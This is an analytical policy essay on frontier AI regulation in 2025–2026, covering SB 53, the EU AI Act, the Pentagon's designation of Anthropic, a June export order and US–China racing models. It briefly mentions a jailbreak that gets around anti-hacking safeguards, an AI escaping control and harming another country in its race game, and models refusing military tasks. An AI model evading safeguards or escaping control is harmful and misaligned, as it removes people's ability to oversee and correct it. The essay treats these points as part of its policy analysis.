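Europe's AI Act shows how slowly legislation can move. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 transformed the negotiations, during which legislators added these rules. They began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Institute for Law & AI recommends interpreting frontier developers' duty to report incidents according to its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily.

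There is still no good measurement of how these laws have affected investment or model releases. Measuring this would be hard because the laws apply to all the leading developers at once, leaving no comparison group. OpenAI's releases in June, July and September 2026 suggest that SB 53 hasn't caused long delays, but they can't rule out short ones or show what a licensing law would do.

### Forecast costs and measured costs

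Many of the large numbers in this debate are forecasts. From the New World cites one analyst's estimate that a single US reporting rule could take up to 1,140 hours of work per business, and warns that dozens of such rules would together cost billions. That is about seven months of work for one employee, which is a real burden for a start-up but trivial for a frontier company. The Cato Institute paper cites projections that AI could raise the world's output by 2–10% within a few years, and warns that state laws could put some of this gain at risk. But these are projections of AI's value, and no one has measured how much of it a given law would destroy.

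| Rule | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule for AI developers | Up to 1,140 hours of work per business | Forecast |
| State AI laws | An unknown part of a 2–10% gain in world output | Forecast of AI's benefits, without an estimate for the laws |
| GDPR | 47% fewer new apps | Measured, but the cause is partly uncertain |
| GDPR | 32% loss of benefit to app users | Calculated from a model of the market |
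| SB 53 | No visible long delay in OpenAI's releases | Casual observation |

Forecasts of the harm a rule would prevent are no more certain than forecasts of the innovation it would hold back. Anyone who rejects estimates of extinction risk as guesswork should be equally cautious about estimates of lost innovation, though researchers can at least measure a rule's cost once it is in force.

### What fast progress does to the argument

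Rapid progress strengthens premise 1. METR's time horizons have grown more than tenfold since March 2025, when California's legislature was considering SB 53. According to the National Law Review, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year, but only from January 2027. Legislators would still have to pass them.

The same progress can make mistakes by developers more expensive, and the market doesn't charge developers for most of the harm they might do to strangers. A rule is worthwhile if

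e × L > C

where L is the expected harm without the rule, e is the share of that harm that the rule prevents, and C is its cost. Fast progress may lower e, because the rule becomes outdated, while raising L. In this invented example, progress makes a rule half as effective but triples the harm at stake:

| Situation | Share prevented | Expected harm | Harm prevented | Cost of the rule | Net benefit |
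|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 20% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fast progress, same cost | 10% | $30 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fast progress, triple the cost | 10% | $30 billion | $3 billion | $4.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

Whether an imperfect rule becomes more or less worthwhile as AI advances thus depends on how its burden changes. Publishing a safety plan takes roughly the same effort however capable the model is. Holding back a model forgoes more benefits as models become more useful, so a licensing office that makes many mistakes does more damage every year. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case against error-prone licensing and weakens the case against disclosure and incident reporting. Licensing could still be worthwhile if the expected harm grew much faster than the benefits, or if the office were good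 at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. This answers premise 1 better than doing nothing or passing a detailed law, because officials would gain knowledge before they had to use it. But it depends on officials learning fast enough. If AI research speeds up as much as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might, the need for strict rules could become clear only a few months before the rules have to work. In the EU, more than four years passed between the first draft of the AI Act and the Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models.

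## The claim that state power is the greater danger, and US actions in 2026

A government could also do harm by controlling AI too well. It might use its control over frontier AI to watch its citizens, or to punish companies that criticise it. Anarchists object to all state authority, but many people who accept the state, and want it to protect the public, share this particular fear. Their argument runs roughly like this:

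1. Frontier AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Governments already have armies, police and prisons, which companies lack.
3. Officials will sooner or later turn powers created for safety to other purposes.
4. That abuse would do more harm than the AI that the powers restrain.
5. Therefore governments should not have such powers over frontier AI.

This argument is inconsistent with capability scepticism, because premise 1 assumes that AI is, or soon will be, very powerful. The conclusion depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Two US government actions in 2026 provide evidence about premise 3.

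### Howard's warning and its successors

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, gave an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He thought that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and that they would concentrate power and might undo society's gains from the Enlightenment. He preferred openly developed models that anyone could study, so that society could find and counter harms together. This approach works only if open models help defenders at least as much as attackers.

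Howard didn't trust companies either. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a technology's greatest risks usually come from the people who control it.

Dean Ball, who calls the state a tragic necessity, argues against a ban in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. He says that enforcing one would require mass surveillance, seizures of private property and controls on the movement of capital. He considers these measures worse than the danger they are meant to prevent, partly because he doubts that AI will cause human extinction. On his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he gave three reasons for this doubt: researchers have made more progress on alignment than many expected, companies will keep their data from one another so that no single AI knows everything, and extra intelligence is of limited help with practical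 problems. He makes an exception for engineered diseases and supports strong protections against them. Someone who finds his three reasons weak could share his fear of the state and still reject premise 4.

Legal powers also outlast the officials who ask for them. Suppose each administration has a 10% chance of abusing a certain power. Over five administrations, the chance that at least one abuses it is

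1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

so people who trust the present government still have a reason to withhold the power.

### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The first case began as a disagreement over a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

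In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

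Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that these measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Before using it, he must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Anthropic challenged the second, a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, in a separate court.

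Lin suspended the measures within a month, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the 2010 law. Hegseth had said that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's risk memo, written one business day after his announcement, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later its author emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

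The government has a serious argument about the original dispute. Armed forces can't easily depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic had suggested that officers call the company when they needed an exception to its rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier; she objected to the much wider punishment.

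On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the 2018 law. It found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

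The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much the Pentagon's distrust could justify. At the appeals hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the label, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had noted that every model of this kind is a "black box", so unpredictability was no reason to single out Anthropic.

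In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies and businesses can use it.

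### The export order of 12 June

The second case involved a power that Congress created to control exports. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible way to get around safeguards against hacking, known as a jailbreak. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years but had never applied export controls to a model.

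Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, Americans included. The department lifted the ban on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's safety protections, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*.

The order was poorly suited to its purpose. If someone could trick Fable into helping with a cyberattack, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who were among those best placed to repair the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that as many as 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, though some will have become US citizens.

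Customers abroad lost access for about two and a half weeks and learned that it could happen again. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government soon published a model built on a Chinese one, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but strong models take time to train, so work on them must have started before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser also predict a lasting loss of trust. Testing that prediction would require data on how many foreign customers switched suppliers and stayed away after Fable returned.

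Because the order came soon after the Pentagon dispute, it raised fears that the administration was pursuing a grudge. According to The Economist, those fears eased when officials also appeared to make OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes personal retaliation a less likely motive for the June order than for the February measures, though it doesn't show that the order was well designed.

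The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has the milder power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it has opened an inquiry into harm that AI may do to minors. An inquiry doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a model, though a company must spend time and money answering it.

### Abuse of power or lack of rules

Opponents of regulation see these events as proof of premise 3. They argue that if officials would stretch a law against saboteurs to punish a critic, they could do much worse with the power to license every model. In February Hegseth had to choose between two awkward threats, but an official who controlled licences could hint that the company's next model might not get one.

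Supporters of legislation reply that officials improvised because Congress had given them no proper rules. The Economist describes a government making up rules "on the fly" and calls for formal ones. Under its proposal, elected leaders would decide how much risk to accept and leave the testing to technical experts.

The reply fits the June order well. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed any licensing. When officials became worried about Fable, they used export controls, which distinguish people by nationality rather than by what they might do with a model. A law like the one Amodei proposes would have let them act on the flaw itself, after a test and for all users. Customers might still have lost Fable for two weeks, but they would have known why and what would bring it back.

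The reply fits the designation badly, because there the law already set limits:

| Action | Limits in the law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the 2010 law | An adversary must pose a risk of sabotage; officials must consider milder measures and tell Congress about them | Officials broke the limits, and Lin stopped them |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The company may ask a court to review it within 60 days | A court reviewed it and sided with the government |
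| Ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | No law allowed it | Lin stopped it |
| Export order | No settled rules for AI models | Officials lifted it after Anthropic changed Fable |

Limits in a law did not restrain officials in advance, but they gave a judge grounds to intervene. How much such limits help depends on the judge. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the Pentagon's needs during a military conflict against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court ruled 200 days after Anthropic had asked for review, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had given itself to remove Claude.

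Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic is a litigant, but the worry extends beyond Anthropic. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress wrote the law at issue with different threats in mind. A licensing law for frontier AI would probably also rest on national security grounds, and judges might defer to officials in the same way. Supporters of such a law therefore need more than a right of appeal. They could require officials to point to a failed test, and make any order expire after a few weeks unless a court renews it.

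Court records are unusually good evidence of what officials did, because the government had to disclose its reasons and Lin could compare them with its conduct. The records prove that such abuse can happen, but not how common it is, since undisputed uses of power rarely reach a court. Most of this evidence also concerns one administration and one company. Ball points out in Reason that Anthropic had hired officials from the previous administration and given $25 million to a political group that mostly supports Democrats. A company with fewer political enemies might have been treated better, although a safeguard is of little use if it protects only the government's allies.

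The cases provide even less evidence about premise 4. Comparing the harm the June order did with the harm it prevented would require knowing how easily hackers could have exploited the jailbreak. No one has identified an AI accident that the designation prevented. The Pentagon was trying to remove a company's safeguards, so its conduct is little evidence of what an agency with a duty to protect the public would do.

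The argument is also weaker against milder interventions. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic feared losing through the designation, so an official can't do much to a frontier company by threatening it with that penalty. The best reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that mild controls tend to grow into severe ones, but this is a prediction about later laws, which people could oppose separately.

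### Power in a few companies

If the state leaves frontier AI alone, a handful of companies will control it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Whatever his motives, it is reasonable to ask why a company's executives should decide how a democracy defends itself when voters can't remove them as they can a president.

In other ways, companies are easier to resist than states. Customers can leave them, rivals can undercut them, and they can't imprison anyone. Having several companies also means no single one controls everything, though it increases the chance that at least one behaves badly. If five companies each have a 10% chance of abusing their AI, the chance that at least one does is again 41%.

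Restrictions on release can make this worse. The Economist warns that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, "the few with access would acquire great power". Those few would include developers as well as the government. Requiring a licence to train a model would avoid this, because nobody would have the model until officials approved it, but it would give officials more control over development.

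Leaving companies unregulated doesn't keep frontier AI from the state either, because governments can buy it. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but Reason reports that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and rules out surveillance and autonomous weapons only where law or policy already does. The Pentagon got this access without a licensing office. Anyone who fears the state's use of AI therefore needs laws that limit what the government itself may do with it, and opposing the regulation of developers won't produce those laws.

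As a technical alternative, Reason proposes building models that refuse to violate people's rights no matter who asks. Developers can't yet do this reliably. The proposal is also legally risky, because the court said in its September ruling that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model designed to refuse certain military tasks. Unless the full court reverses that ruling, a developer that follows the proposal risks the same designation as Anthropic.

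### Why capability raises the stakes on both sides

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI could remove this check. Suppose that one analyst can keep watch on 20 people. Watching all 340 million Americans would then take 17 million analysts. If an AI system could do the same work for 10 cents per person per day, it would cost

340 million × $0.10 × 365 ≈ $12.4 billion a year

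which a large government could afford. These numbers are invented, but the cost of a given AI ability tends to fall quickly, whereas the cost of an analyst doesn't. Laws that were adequate when surveillance was expensive may therefore stop protecting people without anyone having changed them.

Capable models strengthen companies as well. In April, a few weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, and the government began discussing how to use the model even though it had called the company a security risk. According to news reports cited in the District Court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had started to deploy it. Ball thinks the administration backs down from opponents who can retaliate. If he is right, a powerful model protects its owner against political pressure. That protection is welcome if the pressure is an abuse, but it would also help a reckless company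 resist a legitimate safety rule.

More capable AI therefore makes premises 1 and 2 more alarming but doesn't settle premise 4. If competition keeps several companies at about the same level, rivals and customers can restrain each of them, and the state remains the larger threat. If one company automates its research and pulls far ahead, rivals and customers can no longer restrain it, and perhaps only a government could. A government that waited until then would be dealing with a company whose help it needed, and would probably improvise again.

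## The claim that rival countries will not stop, and the evidence from China

A government that controlled its own AI companies would still have no authority over companies abroad. Some people who think frontier AI is dangerous, and would trust their own state to restrain it, still oppose restraint because they expect China to continue and take the lead.

The fullest statement of this view comes from Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*. Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, is now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He describes three constraints on any attempt to limit AI development: nobody can verify it, states follow their own interests, and AI's benefits make restraint unpopular. Written as premises, his case is:

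1. Outsiders can't tell whether a country is training a dangerous AI model.
2. States break costly promises when it suits them, and AI offers too much wealth and military power for restraint to suit them.
3. AI helps so many people that voters won't accept limits on it for long.
4. Limits on development would therefore bind democracies while their rivals went on.
5. The world is safer if democracies lead in AI.
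6. Therefore the United States should not restrict the development of frontier AI.

Koonin explains premise 1 by comparing AI with weapons. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and uranium, which inspectors can find. A biological weapon needs less, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. AI developers use chips that anyone can buy and methods that anyone can read about, and they can copy a finished model in seconds. He supports premise 2 by pointing to climate agreements, which countries signed and then failed to keep.

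He opposes only some kinds of regulation. He wants frontier companies to keep records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them to a government body in confidence. He also sees merit in letting that body demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. But he rejects official approval before release, and any rule that slows Western developers without slowing others equally, which he calls "strategic abdication".

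Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. Koonin says public resistance is about how people use AI, not whether America should stay at the frontier, but a majority in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll favoured slowing AI development. Support for a slowdown could still fade if voters came to blame it for a delayed cancer drug. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which in turn depends on both premises 1 and 2.

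### Detecting a training run

Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, in the training text. With an illustrative 15 trillion of these, the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. That is about one sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, and it is also below the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Koonin is right that such a run would be hard to spot, but these laws don't aim their frontier duties at models that small.

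Larger runs need much more equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and its equipment draws 170 megawatts. If chips run at 30% of their peak speed during training and use as much power as Horinger's, a 90-day run needs roughly:

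| Training run | Operations | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin's example | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 3 megawatts |
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 22,000 | 46 megawatts |
| Everything Horinger could do | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 81,000 | 170 megawatts |

The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power and could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time.

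Nobody can hide a site of that size. Epoch AI used satellite photographs to date the opening of each building at Horinger, looking at the cooling towers, the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images, and the cars parked outside, and it publishes the results openly. Sites like this are also slow to build. At Horinger, more than a year and a half passed between clearing the land and opening the first building. Koonin warns that a company could escape regulation by moving abroad, but it could not take its data centres with it.

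Satellites can show how much computing a site can do, but not what it is doing. A data centre that runs existing models for customers looks the same from above as one that trains a new model. Power use is also a poor guide to medium-sized runs. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. A run at California's threshold would use about 0.2% of China's capacity. Outsiders previously knew so little about that capacity that estimates differed by a factor of 15.

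Chips are harder to hide than electricity, because few companies make them. The same run would use more than a quarter of the chips at Horinger, and an inspector who knew where the chips were could ask what they were being used for. Owners of rented computers already have part of the answer, because they know who pays the bill. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses foreign computing power unless it makes the owners identify their customers. Premise 1 is therefore true of small projects, false of the largest sites, and true of the runs in between only as long as governments don't track chips and customers.

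### Why thresholds wear out

A fixed limit on the size of training runs also goes out of date as training methods improve, and inspectors can't fix that. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then in four years Koonin's rented computers will be enough to produce an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If it halves every six months, they will be enough in two years.

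A developer can catch up sooner by training its model on a leading model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. Parekh names this as one of three ways Chinese companies have kept up, along with using smuggled Nvidia chips and renting chips abroad.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, the threshold no longer matters for that model. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. An agreement that covered training but not publication would leave everyone with the capabilities of the last permitted release.

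Governments could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Limiting research would slow the improvements that make a fixed threshold less effective. It would also mean telling scientists what they may study, which people who fear state power have good reason to resist. A fixed threshold might be good enough for pacing that lasts a year or two, but it is clearly inadequate for a ban meant to last decades.

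### Whether China is racing

Premise 4 assumes that China's government wants to develop frontier AI as fast as it can. The government's rules on AI are one piece of evidence against this. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China has regulated algorithms since 2021 and generative AI since 2023. Before a company offers an AI service to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

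China's requirement that public AI services be reviewed before release disproves the common claim that the country doesn't regulate AI, and it shows that such review can coexist with fast progress. But the requirement wouldn't cover a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research. The rules also censor models' output, so they are partly a means of political control. They are weak evidence of whether Beijing would limit the training of more capable models.

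Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is more puzzling. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington allowed limited exports, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip, even though it was better than the Chinese alternatives. They conclude that China is not in an all-out sprint. China could have given up a lot of computing power by doing this. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

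Alternatively, Beijing may be racing over a longer period and want a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Both explanations suggest that its leaders don't expect the next year or two to decide everything. Chinese companies seem more eager for computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China rents at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

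In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown on equal terms, although China's reaction to the pacing call is often quoted as a refusal. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, the spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The essay had also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. It asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), so Beijing was responding to someone who wanted it both to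 slow down and to stay behind.

In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

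When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would do. A country that is behind gains from slowing the leader, and statements don't commit it to anything. Still, his words make it harder to treat China's refusal as a known fact, since nobody has yet made Beijing an offer it could accept or reject.

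Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Koonin recommends similarly narrow agreements, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems, partly because he thinks some are easier to verify. But checking whether an officer really approved a strike may well be harder than counting data centres.

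### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on whether they compare models or chips. In late November Parekh put the American lead in models at nine months, up from between three and six. This is a commentator's estimate, not a test result, and Castillo and Chan note that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is similar.

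A nine-month lag now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the leader can complete tasks about 5.7 times as long as its rival can. When horizons doubled every seven months, the same lag meant a factor of about 2.4.

China is far behind the United States in AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger data center has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 and will probably stay far behind it until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Part of the reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten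 times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### The dispute over chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and people disagree about whether the restrictions slowed China down. Graylin and Rosenwasser say they failed. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper systems and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, which depends heavily on price, and are weak evidence of which models are most capable.

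Anthropic disagrees. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial reason to want them short of chips. But Epoch AI also attributes Huawei's lag to export controls. Chinese technology leaders were themselves lowering expectations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

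Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. A company can copy a leading model with a modest number of chips, but it needs far more to run thousands of experiments or millions of agents. If AI starts doing most AI research, the shortage of chips will therefore hurt China more than it has so far.

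Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted, so a narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect. Without them, the gap might have closed. A better test began in November, when Washington and the American companies moved to block smuggled chips, remote access and copying at the same time, according to Parekh. If the controls work, the lag should grow well beyond nine months during 2027. Graylin and Rosenwasser will have a much stronger case if it doesn't.

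### The race as a game

Game theory can show when the race argument holds. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to pace. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth g, and the other loses the same amount. Each country that races also imposes an expected loss of r on both, because an AI that escaped from one would harm the other too. With g = 5 and r = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

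| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

The United States gets more by racing whether China paces (2 instead of 0) or races (−6 instead of −8). The same is true for China, so both race and end up at −6, although both would prefer to pace together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this case Koonin is right that a country loses by holding back alone.

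If r is 6 instead, racing alone yields −1, which is worse than 0, and racing against a racing rival yields −12, which is worse than the −11 from pacing alone. Each country then does better by pacing, whether or not the other does. In this game, a country does better by racing only if g is greater than r.

Trump evidently thinks g is very large. Castillo and Chan quote him saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this view relies on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he argues that AI abilities spread within months. If so, a winner wouldn't keep the prize for long, and g is small.

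The race argument is in some tension with itself. Its proponents claim that China is so close behind that any pause would forfeit the lead, but also that whoever leads will gain a lasting advantage. These claims can both be true if AI is about to start improving itself, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. But an opponent of pacing who relies on this possibility can't also dismiss self-improvement as science fiction. Anyone who thinks self-improvement is near should also expect r to be larger, since many supporters of pacing fear rapid self-improvement most.

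### What a lead can pay for

The United States is ahead of China and could give up some of its lead, but the table treats the two countries as level and their choices as all or nothing. Suppose the lead is nine months and China continues at full speed. If American developers slowed to two thirds of their present pace, they would lose four months of lead a year, so the lead would last 27 months. If they stopped entirely for a year, they would finish three months behind. If the lead were only three months, even the milder slowdown would use it up in nine months.

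The argument that rival countries will not stop probably overstates what the United States would lose by slowing down. A follower that learns by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down, so China might slow too, even without an agreement. Publishing American research openly would have the opposite effect, because it would give China more to copy.

A country therefore loses little by restraining its own AI development when its lead is long, when its rival depends on copying, or when the rule hardly slows anyone. The race argument is very weak against requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents, because they hardly slow development. It is strongest against a long pause by a country with a short lead and a rival that can innovate without help.

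### What a verified agreement changes

An agreement changes the game if each side can catch the other cheating. Suppose both promise to pace, and a country that secretly races is caught with probability q, after which both race. Keeping the promise is worth 0, so cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − q)(g − r) − 2rq < 0

which means that q must be greater than (g − r)/(g + r). With g = 5 and r = 3, a 25% chance of detection is enough. With g = 20 it would have to be about 74%. Inspectors therefore don't need to find every hidden computer, which is the standard that Koonin's example implies, but they need to be much better if leaders think the winner takes everything.

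The terms of an agreement also matter. One that froze the present gap would leave China permanently behind, so Beijing might value it at −2 instead of 0. With the other numbers unchanged, the necessary chance of detection rises from 25% to 50%. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which makes a slowdown by one side safer, but they also give China less reason to sign an agreement and keep it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models was a similar signal to every other country.

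The formula also depends on detecting violations in time. If AI abilities double every few months, a country that cheats for half a year could gain a large advantage before anyone responds. Faster progress makes verification more valuable but harder, since inspectors must find a violation within weeks.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that research on verification is already under way and compares it with work on nuclear tests. One of its examples is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The example suggests that rivals can cooperate on verification, but that it can take them many years. The two countries signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, argued for years about how to measure them, and brought the treaty into force only in 1990.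 Supporters of pacing think they have a few years at most, so the think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, before either country has agreed to slow down.
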